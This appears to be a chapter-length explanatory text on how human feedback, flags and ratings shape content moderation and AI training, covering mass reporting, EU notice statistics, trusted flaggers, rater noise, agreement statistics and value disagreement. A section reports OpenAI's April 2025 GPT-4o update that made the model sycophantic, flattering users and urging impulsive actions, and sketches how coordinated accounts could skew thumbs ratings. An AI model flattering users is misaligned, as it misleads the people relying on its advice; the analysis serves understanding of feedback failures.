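This score corrects for exposure, using posts in place of views. Among the top 1 per cent by this score, about 64 per cent had lost their accounts. The correction thus removed some of the false alarms, but it could not help with the suspended users who had never received a flag, about 40 per cent of the total. Suspension isn't a fully independent measure of bad behaviour, because reports were one of the ways Yahoo's staff learned about it.

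### Mass reporting

Real groups have behaved like the hostile group in the worked example. In 2007 a group of bloggers began "Operation Smackdown", a campaign against pro-Muslim videos on YouTube. Crawford and Gillespie describe how the organisers gave supporters step-by-step flagging instructions, compiled playlists of targets and announced a video of the day on Twitter. The organisers told supporters to choose the category "promotes terrorism", regardless of how a reviewer might have classified the video, and celebrated each removal.

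People also use reports against individuals. For *The weaponization of platform governance*, Meisner (2023) interviewed people who make their living on social media and had experienced mass reporting, targeted and automated flagging intended to get someone's posts removed or account banned. The attacks also restricted the victims' access to help from the platform. One participant in the study by Zhang et al. had colleagues whose accounts were suspended after groups falsely reported them for spam or something else. Such interviews show how the attack works and how it harms victims, but not what share of all flags is malicious.

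Platforms could give less weight to flags that arrive together from accounts that often act together. But coordination isn't proof of bad faith. Another participant described a friend who asked their group chat to report an upsetting post, which would look like a small attack in the platform's data. A better filter would require complaints from people who usually disagree with each other, much as X's Community Notes requires agreement between such people before it publishes a note. But this would also slow down reports of abuse that only one community recognises.

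### What becomes of notices in the European Union

The DSA obliges platforms to publish what they do with illegal-content notices, but the figures don't show how many notices succeed. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares two official records for the second half of 2025 that should agree: the platforms' own transparency reports and the EU database in which platforms log their moderation actions.

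| Platform | Actions after user notices: own report | Same, EU database | Actions after trusted flaggers' notices: own report | Same, EU database |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Facebook | 155,213 | 186,213 | 1,116 | 809 |
| Instagram | 89,275 | 81,599 | 476 | 208 |
| LinkedIn | 484 | 24,570 | – | – |
| Pinterest | 1,362 | 335 | 362 | – |
| Snapchat | 2,961 | 1,755,538 | 407 | 390 |
| TikTok | 95,993 | 59,412 | 120 | 163 |
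| X | 388,095 | – | 922 | – |
| YouTube | 418,761 | 210,933 | 84 | 1 |

Snapchat's two figures differ by a factor of nearly 600, and they can't be divided to get a success rate because the table counts actions, not notices. Social Media Today's coverage of TikTok's report gives the number of user reports but not the share that led to action. It quotes the company as having received 56,549 user reports of illegal hate speech in the same six months, covering 30,128 separate items. People therefore often reported the same item, nearly twice on average.

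User notices of illegal content start only a tiny part of moderation on these platforms. The platforms reported that such notices led to about 1.15 million actions. They also reported about 794 million actions taken on their own initiative under their terms and conditions, or roughly 690 for each one that followed a notice. The notices don't include ordinary complaints about rule-breaking, so this ratio understates what users contribute.

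A platform's moderation decision can also be wrong. The European Commission reports that users have appealed against 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' own channels since the DSA gave them that right, and that platforms reversed 30 per cent. People presumably appeal when they think they have a case, so the error rate for all decisions is probably lower. But a classifier trained on the original decisions, without the later reversals, would learn from tens of millions of labels that the platforms had withdrawn.

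### Trusted flaggers

One response to uneven flags is to give more attention to people with a good record. YouTube did this in 2014 with "super flaggers", who could report up to 20 videos at a time. The DSA now requires platforms to give priority to notices from organisations with "trusted flagger" status, though the platform still decides what to do. The regulator in the organisation's home country awards the status. According to the European Commission's *Trusted flaggers under the Digital Services Act (DSA)*, applicants must be based in the EU, show expertise in detecting illegal content, be independent of the platforms, and work diligently, accurately and objectively. Trusted flaggers must also publish yearly reports.

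Agence Europe puts the number of trusted flaggers at more than 70. The Commission's list includes the Central Bank of Ireland, which flags scams, a French animal welfare group and many organisations that protect copyright. Platforms have also long run their own schemes. Radel-Cormann (2026) reports in *Publication of a study on trusted flaggers and Commission's draft guidelines* that a study for the Commission counted 47 voluntary schemes, 31 of them run by platforms, and found that the schemes often chose members by reputation.

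Point de Contact, a French trusted flagger, sent 29,640 notices in 2025, and platforms removed 28,800 items, or 97 per cent, according to Better Internet for Kids. For child protection the rate was 99.88 per cent. These are the organisation's own figures. They show that platforms nearly always agreed with it, but an organisation that reports mostly obvious cases will have a higher removal rate than one that reports doubtful ones. The eight platforms in the table reported only about 3,500 actions in half a year after notices from all trusted flaggers combined, so either most of Point de Contact's removals happened on other services or the two sides count differently.

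Priority also depends on having a working channel. e-Enfance (2026), a French trusted flagger for child protection, graded platforms' channels. X, Pinterest, Roblox and Reddit promised priority but offered no way to track a notice. On Twitch, Temu and several others, the form didn't mention trusted flaggers at all, so their notices risked ending up among ordinary reports. Some smaller sites had no working form.

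Trusted flaggers report only what they consider illegal, so their notices are more precise than judgments of harm but much narrower. If a country allows people to advise parents to smack their children, a child protection group there has no grounds to report that advice under the DSA, even if its experts consider it harmful.

### Thumbs up, thumbs down

Third parties flag public posts, but usually only the person who asked a chatbot a question sees the answer and can give it a thumbs rating. The platform therefore can't average ratings from many viewers of the same answer. People whom the answer affects, such as a six-year-old whose parent asked for advice on discipline, may have no way to rate it.

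The parent can also press thumbs-up after reading the answer but before trying any of it. The rating can then reflect whether the answer was clear and pleasant, and perhaps whether it agreed with what the parent already thought, but not whether the boy stopped hitting his brother. The parent may also press thumbs-down on a correct answer they didn't want to hear. Paid raters like flattery too, but they seldom have a personal stake in the answers they rate.

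Selection bias affects ratings as well as flags. If satisfied users rarely rate and annoyed ones often do, the share of thumbs-down ratings overstates dissatisfaction. The share can also understate it, because people who dislike a chatbot may leave without rating anything.

### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, because it had made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest account. The company released the update on 24 and 25 April, and found that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday 27 April it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

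The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including an additional reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that user feedback, which "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses", probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy.

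Adding a useful signal can make training favour flattery. Suppose the parent asks whether smacking the boy yesterday was a mistake. On a scale from 0 to 1, the primary signal scores a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the signal learned from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings scores them 0.4 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal has weight w and the primary signal has weight 1 − w, the flattering answer wins when 0.5w exceeds 0.2(1 − w), which happens when w is above about 29 per cent. Raising w past that point switches training from favouring candour to favouring flattery, even if no user has changed their mind. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI has not published its real weights.

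User ratings also helped the update through testing. Before a release, OpenAI gives the new model to a small number of users and compares thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between side-by-side answers, and usage patterns. These users seemed to like the update. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and relied on the favourable user results. OpenAI therefore used user ratings both to train the model and to judge whether the training had worked, much like the kind of circular test that Ziegler and colleagues had warned against in 2019.

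OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* blames the company's focus on short-term feedback and promises to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It is uncertain how much of the problem came from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment, said that the memory feature had contributed in some cases, and published no experiment that removed only the thumbs signal. It did not give up user ratings, but said it would add tests for sycophancy and allow poor behaviour to block a release even when user metrics look good.

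OpenAI's two write-ups deal with users who rated sincerely. Someone trying to distort the ratings would have an advantage over people who mass-report posts, because a chatbot lets users create the items they judge. They could repeatedly ask for praise of smacking, press thumbs-down until the model produced it, and then press thumbs-up. Limiting how many ratings count from each account would stop one person rating many times from a single account, but not a coordinated group using a thousand accounts.

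## How noisy are value labels?

Two raters who both read the smacking answer carefully can still give it different harm scores, and one rater can score it differently on a second reading. *Noise* (2021), by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, divides such variation into three kinds. Level noise occurs when some judges are stricter overall than others, pattern noise when judges rank cases differently, and occasion noise when the same judge varies from one occasion to another.

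### Level, pattern and occasion noise

Suppose the chatbot gives three answers about the boy who hits his brother. The first recommends giving him a light smack, the second locking him in his bedroom for an hour, and the third telling him that nobody loves a boy who hits. Three raters score the harmfulness of each answer from 0 to 100 on Monday, and one of them, Ana, scores the answers again on Thursday. The scores in this example are invented.

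| Rater and day | Light smack | Locked bedroom | "Nobody loves you" | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana, Monday | 40 | 60 | 80 | 60 |
| Ben, Monday | 20 | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| Chloe, Monday | 80 | 60 | 40 | 60 |
| Ana, Thursday | 55 | 45 | 80 | 60 |

Ben gives every answer 20 points less than Ana does on Monday but puts the three in the same order, so the two differ only in level. Chloe has the same average as Ana and the opposite order, which is pattern noise. By Thursday Ana's average hasn't moved, but she now thinks the smack is worse than the locked bedroom. That is occasion noise. (Calling Chloe's order "noise" assumes that the project wants one ranking for everybody. She may just have firm views about smacking.)

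How much each kind of noise matters depends on the type of label. If a score above 50 counts as harmful, Ana marks two answers as harmful on Monday and Ben marks one. In preference comparisons, Ana and Ben would pick the same answer in all three pairs, because comparisons remove level noise. The other kinds remain, so Chloe would reverse all three of Ana's choices, and by Thursday Ana would reverse one of her own.

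If the three kinds of noise are independent, their variances add. If each has a standard deviation of 10 points, the total standard deviation is the square root of 300, or about 17 points. Eliminating occasion noise would only reduce it to about 14. A team that collects one score per rater and item can't separate pattern noise from occasion noise, because it doesn't know whether Chloe would put the items in the same order again.

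*Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026) includes a case of level noise. In the third round of labelling, a new rater marked 66.7 per cent of items as stigmatising, while the two returning raters marked 30.0 and 24.7 per cent. Differences in strictness explain only part of the disagreement. If the three had labelled the same items and differed only in strictness, they would all have agreed on about 58 per cent of them, but agreement in that round was 39 per cent.

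Occasion noise is harder to find in published data because few projects ask anyone the same question twice. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated a total of 75 preference comparisons after three days. They preferred the same answer both times in 68.0 per cent of cases, though with only 75 comparisons the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 57 to 79 per cent. The observed rate was 73.9 per cent where they had first called one answer much better, and 58.6 per cent where they had called it slightly better. The researchers then tested their models only on the "much better" comparisons.

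The 68 per cent figure is what we would see if a person had a favourite in every pair and picked it 80 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68). Two people with the same favourites, each picking them 80 per cent of the time, would also agree with each other only 68 per cent of the time. Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers agreed 63 per cent of the time in 2022, so much of their disagreement might have been occasion noise, though the two projects used different people and different questions.

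Other judgments are steadier. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters used a five-point scale to score how similar two AI responses were. When they saw the same pair again after a long delay and in reverse order, their scores changed by an average of only 0.21 to 0.33 points. But judging similarity doesn't require raters to decide what is good or harmful. Some changes between occasions are also systematic rather than random, because a rater's standard can shift steadily with practice.

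### What kappa and alpha correct for

Most projects measure agreement between raters and leave self-consistency aside. A raw percentage is the simplest measure. But raters who labelled at random would also agree sometimes, and would agree very often if one label were much more common than the other. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Amidei (2020), in *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity*, gives the general formula, which in slightly different notation is

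κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

where Po is the observed agreement and Pe is the agreement expected by chance, if each rater handed out labels at random in their usual proportions. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for anything worse. Cohen's version is for two raters, and Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more.

The correction makes a large difference when harmful items are rare. Suppose two raters label 1,000 answers in each of two datasets, and agree on 940 answers in each. Each rater calls 5 per cent of the answers harmful in the first dataset and half of them harmful in the second.

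| | Harm is rare | Half are harmful |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both say harmful | 20 | 470 |
| Only the first rater says harmful | 30 | 30 |
| Only the second rater says harmful | 30 | 30 |
| Both say harmless | 920 | 470 |
| Observed agreement | 94% | 94% |
| Chance agreement | 90.5% | 50% |
| Kappa | 0.37 | 0.88 |

In the first dataset, chance agreement is 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.905, so kappa is 0.035 divided by 0.095, or about 0.37. In the second, kappa is 0.44 divided by 0.5, or 0.88.

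This is known as the prevalence effect. The low kappa is informative, though it can look like a defect in the statistic because the raters agree equally often in both datasets. When harm is rare, the raters agree on only 20 of the 80 answers that at least one of them calls harmful. In the other dataset, they agree on 470 of 530. That difference matters for training a classifier to find harmful answers.

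Kappa is uninformative when very few items are harmful. *Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts* (2023) gives the example of a batch of 100 posts, one of them hateful. If one rater finds it and the other misses it, they agree on 99 per cent of the posts, but kappa is 0. In *PairPref* (2026), two raters agreed on all 400 of their judgments on one question. Kappa was undefined because both had used only one category, which makes the formula divide zero by zero.

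Gwet's AC1, the coefficient in the stigma study, calculates chance agreement differently and is much less sensitive to rare labels. For the dataset above in which harm is rare, AC1 is 0.93, so the same labels score 0.37 or 0.93 depending on which coefficient the researchers report. Harvey and colleagues cite a review that identified 22 published agreement measures, many of them mathematically equivalent, and add that there is no clear threshold for good agreement.

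Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − Do / De

Do is the average disagreement between labels that different raters gave to the same item. De is the average disagreement between labels drawn at random from the whole dataset. Alpha works with any number of raters, with missing labels, and with scores as well as categories. For categories, the disagreement between two labels is 0 if they match and 1 if they don't. Alpha for the dataset with rare harm is then 0.37, almost the same as kappa. For scores, researchers usually square the difference, so a gap of 50 points counts a hundred times as much as a gap of 5.

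In the table of invented scores, alpha is 0.55 for Ana and Ben on Monday, −0.67 for Ana and Chloe, and 0.74 for Ana's two days. Ana and Ben put the answers in the same order, and their alpha is below 1 only because they differ by 20 points in strictness. If a project uses only the order, alpha on the raw scores understates how well they agree.

### Agreement in recent datasets

Chance-corrected agreement on harm usually falls in the middle of the scale. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), raters labelled tweets in several languages as hateful, offensive or neutral, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.50. They agreed more when separating violent from non-violent hate, where kappa averaged 0.67 and ranged from 0.45 to 0.79. Agreement was 0.71 on adult content but 0.25 on scams. In the stigma study, raters agreed on 66 per cent of items overall, and AC1 was 0.40.

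Average figures for agreement between annotators hide wide variation across studies. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) cites one earlier study with a Cohen's kappa of 0.982 and another with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.19. Complex labelling schemes typically produce lower agreement than a simple yes or no. Many hate speech studies reported no agreement figure, and the researchers knew of none that had checked whether annotators were consistent with themselves.

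For preference comparisons, researchers usually report agreement as a raw percentage. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) lists figures from 60 per cent for music to 77 per cent for text summaries, and warns against comparing them directly. In *TaP* (2025), raters who could also choose a tie agreed on almost 80 per cent of 300 comparisons. Such figures depend on how different the two answers are, so they reflect the choice of items as well as the quality of the raters.

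In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), raters disagreed mostly about whether to call a tie, and much less about which answer was better. Six people compared 120 pairs of answers. The researchers left out one who agreed less with the others than they did among themselves (0.49 against 0.56), which will have raised the reported agreement a little. For the remaining five, alpha was 0.47. In 63 per cent of the disagreements, one person had called a tie and another had picked a winner. Where both picked a winner, kappa averaged 0.68.

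### Why agreement is not validity

Agreement between raters is evidence that a measurement can be repeated (reliability), but not that it is correct (validity). Harvey and colleagues interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation projects, one of whom described how her team labelled trial transcripts for gender stereotypes. Witnesses and lawyers kept interrupting each other, and the labellers couldn't tell whether to count an exchange once or three times. The team decided to label longer stretches of text, which they expected to raise agreement. But the labels lost some validity, because a sexual remark repeated three times now counted once, although repetition probably makes such a remark more damaging.

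Seven of the ten had calculated agreement between raters. Several interviewees acknowledged that high agreement doesn't make labels correct, but they felt they needed it for outsiders to accept their data.

A low figure is just as hard to interpret. Harvey and colleagues distinguish five problems: the rater didn't follow the instructions, the instructions don't settle the case, the item lacks the necessary information, the label depends on the rater's own values, or the wrong kind of rater is doing the work. If raters split over the smacking answer, kappa might be 0.4 because some of them skipped the sentence about smacking, because the guidelines never mention physical punishment, or because the raters disagree about it. Retraining the raters would solve only the first of these.

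Asking the same people again helps tell these apart. Chloe probably has a view about the smacking answer if she scores it 80 both times, but probably doesn't if she scores it 80 and then 30. Abercrombie and colleagues, cited by Harvey and colleagues, found that only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of language-technology research reported such a check. When asked about it, one interviewee said, "I don't know that that's ever been done."

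Repeating questions costs money, and tired raters may relax their standards. Amidei therefore proposes looking for circles in a rater's comparisons, where the rater prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. If ties are allowed, 13 of the 27 possible sets of three answers contain no contradiction, so a rater who chose at random would be consistent 48 per cent of the time. That figure can serve as the chance agreement in kappa. A rater who is consistent on nine out of ten sets then has a kappa of about 0.81.

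This check works only if the rater applies one fixed criterion, since a rater who switches between kindness, clarity and detail can give circular preferences without being careless. Amidei therefore considers the method less suitable for broad criteria such as overall quality, which rules out many value labels. The proposal is also still theoretical and uses invented data.

### Raters who contradict themselves

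In a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Ghafouri and colleagues searched two existing datasets for raters who contradict themselves. They argue that the field has spent years on how to combine preferences and very little time on whether each response is a preference at all.

The first dataset was PRISM, for which Kirk and colleagues had participants rate each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded the slider's position as a score from 1 to 100 but didn't show participants the number. The second dataset was PluriHarms, which has harm scores from 0 to 100.

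The researchers used sentence embeddings to find pairs of items that ought to get the same score. An embedding turns a text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. In PRISM, they required a similarity of at least 0.9 out of 1. In PluriHarms, they accepted 0.7 because nobody had rated the same prompt twice. They called a pair inconsistent if one person's two scores differed by at least 15 points, roughly one standard deviation of such differences.

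| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Similar pairs scored by the same person | 683 | 673 |
| Pairs at least 15 points apart | 136 (19.9%) | 240 (35.7%) |
| Inconsistent share for the median rater | 56.4% | 36.7% |
| Average difference in points | 23.7 | 16.3 |

Some raters give very different scores to the same or similar content. One PRISM participant scored the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, one person scored two prompts 100 and 0, though both asked for help with the same dangerous interference at a nuclear reactor, in different technical terms.

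### Non-attitudes and constructed preferences

To explain such results, Ghafouri and colleagues draw on survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that, on several political issues, people's answers to the same question at different times correlated only weakly. Many seemed to have no opinion but answered anyway. Later researchers have attributed such "non-attitudes" to a wish to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Offering "I don't know" as an option can dramatically change the distribution of answers.

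The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that even people who care about a question often have no ready-made preference, so they construct one when asked, from whatever considerations come to mind. They may then choose one option but give a higher score to the one they rejected. Wording also affects their choices. For example, people choose differently when told that a treatment has a 90 per cent survival rate than when told that it has a 10 per cent mortality rate. Suppose Ana gives the smacking answer 30 when she is thinking about parental authority, and 60 on another day when she thinks first about the boy. Both considerations matter to her, so each score contains some information, but neither reflects a settled view.

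Ghafouri and colleagues sort responses into four types and suggest how to handle each. They applied the scheme to 44 cases in PRISM where the same person had given different scores to identical answers from the same model to the same prompt. The scores differed by 15 to 90 points, and by 35 on average.

| Type of response | What lies behind it | Example from PRISM | Cases | Treatment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
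| Non-attitude | The rater has no preference | Polite reply to "Hello": 10, 50, 100 | 25 | Exclude or give less weight |
| Constructed preference | The rater builds a preference on the spot | Neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87, 54 | 14 | Ask the question better |
| Measurement artefact | The rater misreads the answer or the task | Reply that only repeated the user's words: 47, 1 | 4 | Fix the task or screen raters |
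| Genuine preference | The rater has a real view, perhaps still forming | Reply agreeing with a remark about people who lead insurrections: 63, 85 | 1 | Use for training |

The sample contains only contradictions, so finding one genuine preference among the 44 cases doesn't mean that only one label in 44 is genuine. The 25 non-attitudes have little to do with values, since 18 concern greetings, thanks and similar small talk, and the other seven concern factual questions. Only four of the 44 cases involved a moral or political question, and the researchers classed three of those as constructed preferences and one as genuine. They used the type of content as one criterion for sorting the cases, so this pattern partly results from their method. Still, their evidence about values suggests that raters are undecided, and gives little sign that they have no view.

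The scheme also misses raters who consistently judge the wrong quality. If one person takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, both can pass every repeat test while rating different qualities.

### How well the rates hold up

The rates of inconsistency depend on treating similar texts as the same. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical answers. In the other 71, the participant may have had a good reason to give different scores.

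The median of 56.4 per cent is more doubtful. It seems to come from a much larger pool in the paper's appendix, where 55 per cent of 43,933 similar pairs were at least 15 points apart. According to Kirk and colleagues, an opening prompt in PRISM received up to four answers from different models. If the larger pool matches only the prompts, many of its pairs are cases where a rater liked one model's answer better than another's, which is the comparison raters were asked to make.

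Even the identical answers may not all test whether ratings are stable over time. After the opening turn, PRISM participants saw two answers at once from the same model, and for a prompt like "Hello" these could easily be identical. Giving identical answers different scores side by side is strange, but it doesn't show that a rater changed their mind between sessions.

The PluriHarms rate of 35.7 per cent has a clearer problem. It rests on only seven pairs of prompts. One researcher judged the prompts equivalent in three pairs and one prompt more harmful than the other in the remaining four. Raters should give the two prompts in each of those four pairs different scores. But by the definitions in the appendix, 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" results came from people who scored the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher.

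The three equivalent pairs give a cleaner test, if they really are equivalent. Of 281 results, 29 per cent differed by more than 15 points and 16.7 per cent by more than 30. In the four unequal pairs, 7.9 per cent of results were more than 15 points in the wrong direction. These rates are lower than the headline rates but still high for labels that may determine what a model refuses to answer.

### What happens without the inconsistent raters

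Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing inconsistent raters flips the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6 per cent of prompts. For this they used another measure of inconsistency, which doesn't need similar pairs. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as child harm or privacy, and calculated for each rater and theme

inconsistency = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / variance expected in a random set of the same rater's scores

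A ratio well below 1 means the rater scores prompts on the same theme similarly. Raters below the median ratio gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than raters above it. The researchers infer that inconsistent raters tend to judge more permissively, so their inconsistency is not neutral noise.

Next they simulated votes by repeatedly drawing five raters for each prompt and recording whether most of them had scored it above 50. Compared with draws from all raters, the majority flipped for 17 of the 150 prompts when they drew only from the more consistent half, and for 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. Filtering out the less consistent half therefore changed 11.3 per cent of the verdicts. The published figure of 18.6 per cent matches only the sum of the two counts, 28 out of 150.

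The test's design also raises the number of flips. Li and colleagues deliberately chose many borderline prompts, for which a few votes can change the result. Removing a random half of the raters would presumably have flipped some verdicts too, but the simulation did not include that comparison.

The measure may count careful reading as inconsistency. For example, five prompts about child safety might range from a teacher's question about lesson plans to a request for help with hurting a child. A rater who is alarmed by the topic and scores all five at 90 has no variance within the theme and counts as highly consistent. A rater who distinguishes between the prompts and scores them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 counts as less consistent. This would also explain why the "consistent" raters gave higher scores, even if wavering and permissiveness are unrelated.

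The paper offers no easy way to spot inconsistent raters in advance, since age, education, politics and other traits predicted very little. The researchers did not train a reward model on the filtered labels, and they describe the effect on reward models as an open question.

### Does the noise average out?

Contradictions like these are harmless when many labels are combined, provided that raters err independently. If each of five raters picks the better answer 80 per cent of the time, the majority picks it 94 per cent of the time. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which tests where people prefer to see advertisements in AI answers, repeatedly split its human labels into random halves and estimated people's preferences from each half. The estimates agreed closely, with a reliability of about 0.97 between halves.

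Ghafouri and colleagues answer that some inconsistency is systematic and will remain after averaging. Their data include both random and systematic inconsistency. For two equivalent prompts about finding weaknesses in software, 22 per cent of raters gave scores more than 30 points apart, but the average scores were almost the same, at 48.2 and 49.3. A similar share, 24 per cent, gave scores that far apart for the reactor prompts, but there the averages were 79.6 and 64.7. Each pair had about 90 raters, enough for the differences to cancel out for the software prompts, but the reactor prompts still had a gap of 15 points, which more raters would have measured more precisely without closing.

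One pair of prompts can't show how common such gaps are. Split-half tests can't either, because both halves of the raters normally see the same wording, so it affects both equally. Averaging requires several labels per item, but OpenAI collected only one for most of its InstructGPT comparisons. Its reward model could average out raters' inconsistency across many similar comparisons, but it would also learn any reaction to particular wording that the raters shared.

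Ghafouri and colleagues argue that a label with no information in it needs different handling from a label that is informative only for one wording, and that a single noise term doesn't distinguish them. They are answering a related objection, that better statistical models of rater error could account for all this. They accept that such models exist.

### Is it just inattention?

When one person scores a greeting 10, 50 and 100, inattention may not be the only cause, though it is the simplest explanation. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that such inconsistencies persist among raters who pass attention checks and are consistent on clear-cut items, and that they vary with wording and content.

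Their third equivalent pair, two harmless questions about the education of a bank's executives, supports their view. Only 5 per cent of raters scored these questions more than 30 points apart, while the rates for the software and reactor prompts were more than four times as high. Careless clicking should have affected all three pairs to a similar degree, so inattention probably explains only a small part of the contradictions about harm, and uncertainty about difficult prompts probably explains more.

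The reply is much weaker for the greeting. The researchers classed it as a non-attitude because they couldn't think of a preference that would produce such scores, but a bored participant dragging the slider at random would have produced the same ones. They acknowledge that they can't observe what raters were thinking. The scores aren't worth training on in either case, but bored raters need shorter shifts or attention checks, while raters with no opinion need a button to say so.

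## When raters disagree, is it bias or a difference in values?

Suppose five raters judge the chatbot's advice about the boy who hits his brother. Three mark it as harmful because it suggests that a light smack sometimes works, and two mark it as acceptable. Any of four explanations could account for the split:

- It may be a slip. The two lenient raters skimmed the answer and missed the sentence about smacking.
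- The guidelines may be unclear. They define harmful advice as advice "likely to injure someone". Two raters counted only physical damage, while the other three counted distress as well.
- A bias that people share may have tipped the vote. The answer is fluent and sure of itself, which makes all five raters a little more lenient. Three still object, but the two closest to the boundary let it pass.
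- The raters may differ in their values. All five read every word, understood the guidelines in the same way and looked past the tone. Three think nobody should hit a child, however lightly, and two think that parents may decide.

Whatever the cause of the disagreement, the dataset records three votes against two, and a majority vote produces the same label. But the team should respond differently to each cause. Raters can recheck labels they got wrong by accident, unclear guidelines need rewriting, and bias needs correcting. If raters disagree because their values differ, none of them has made a mistake, but the team still has to decide which view the chatbot should follow.

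### Telling the explanations apart

| Explanation | Test | Result that supports it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Slip | Show the same raters the answer again and ask which sentence decided their label | The lenient raters notice the smack and change their labels |
| Unclear guidelines | State whether distress counts as injury | The split closes |
| Shared bias | Give new raters the same advice in hesitant, clumsy wording | More raters call it harmful |
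| Difference in values | Ask raters separately what they think of smacking, and give them other answers about it | Labels survive the other tests and match the raters' stated views |

A team that skips the first three tests will tend to attribute too much disagreement to differences in values, because it hasn't ruled out other explanations. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, recommend a small pilot study in which researchers examine each disagreement and ask whether clearer instructions would resolve it. They expect a single right answer when people count words in a document, but legitimate disagreement when people draw on their own beliefs to identify sexist or political language. They warn that even then, some of the disagreement will be ordinary error.

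The test for unclear guidelines is the hardest to interpret. A rule that all physical punishment counts as harmful would probably make the five raters agree, but only because the team had settled their moral dispute for them. *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (Sang and Stanton, 2021) describes an experiment by Ross and colleagues in which raters who saw Twitter's definition of hateful conduct partly aligned their own opinions with it, though their agreement was still very low (alpha of 0.29). Kraus and Kroll recount an older case in which researchers who pursued high agreement on violence in television programmes used a scheme that put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would have done.

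### Inferring raters' rules from their labels

Asking raters to explain every label is expensive, and people often can't report accurately how they reached a decision. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, instead work backwards from the labels to the rules a rater seems to follow:

1. A language model lists the safety-related concepts in a dataset, and software merges similar ones. "Bullets" and "gunpowder", for example, become "ammunition". One dataset yielded 483 concepts.
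2. Software records which concepts occur in each text. The researchers keep the concepts factual, such as a mention of a weapon, and leave out whether the mention is harmful.
3. For each rater, a program searches for a short set of rules that reproduces the labels. It treats a text as safe unless a rule applies, and a rule can require several concepts to occur together.
4. The researchers compare one rater's rules with another's, or with rules inferred from experts' labels.

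Suppose the five raters label 300 more answers about parenting. One rater's labels fit the rule "unsafe if the parent or the chatbot mentions hitting a child", so that rater has probably misunderstood whose words to judge. A second rater's labels fit "unsafe if the chatbot suggests hitting a child", and a third's fit "unsafe if the chatbot suggests hitting a child with an object". We can't tell from these rules whether the second and third raters read the guidelines differently or disagree about smacking.

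To check the method, Oesterling and colleagues told one AI rater to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe, and the inferred rules reflected this difference. The rules and a similar scoring model correctly predicted between 71 and 83 per cent of labels from five ordinary AI raters. Oesterling and colleagues then used DICES, a dataset that Aroyo and colleagues released in 2023 to study disagreement about chatbot safety. It contains 350 conversations, each rated by 123 people, with reference labels from safety experts.

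The instructions asked raters to judge only the safety of the chatbot's replies, so raters who applied rules based on what the user had written were making a mistake. Other raters flagged replies that changed the subject without refusing, or that asked follow-up questions about a harmful topic, and the guidelines didn't clearly cover either case. Judgments also differed by age. When a user insisted that the Earth was flat and the chatbot kindly changed the subject to Mount Everest, Millennials tended to call the reply unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it.

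With 350 labels per rater and a long list of concepts, some rules will fit by chance. The comparison also cannot detect biases that raters and experts share. If every rater and expert is swayed by a kind tone, that bias affects both sets of rules and doesn't show up as a difference between them.

### Identity and attitudes

The strongest early evidence that raters' beliefs affect their labels comes from a US study, *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021). It asked 641 people to rate 15 short posts, five of them prejudiced against Black people, and then complete questionnaires about their attitudes. People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated those five posts as less offensive (a correlation of −0.51) and less racist (−0.57). The correlations with conservative politics were −0.37 and −0.44. Women rated the posts 0.32 standard deviations more offensive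 than men did, and Black participants rated them 0.30 standard deviations more offensive than White participants did.

Racist beliefs predicted so much partly because the scale and the posts overlap. The scale measures, among other things, denial of racial inequality, and one of the posts claims that anti-Black racism "isn't that big of a deal". People who agree with that claim will rarely be offended by it. In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six ratings for each, as in an ordinary labelling job. Racist beliefs were still associated with lower ratings of anti-Black posts, but politics, gender and race no longer had a significant association.

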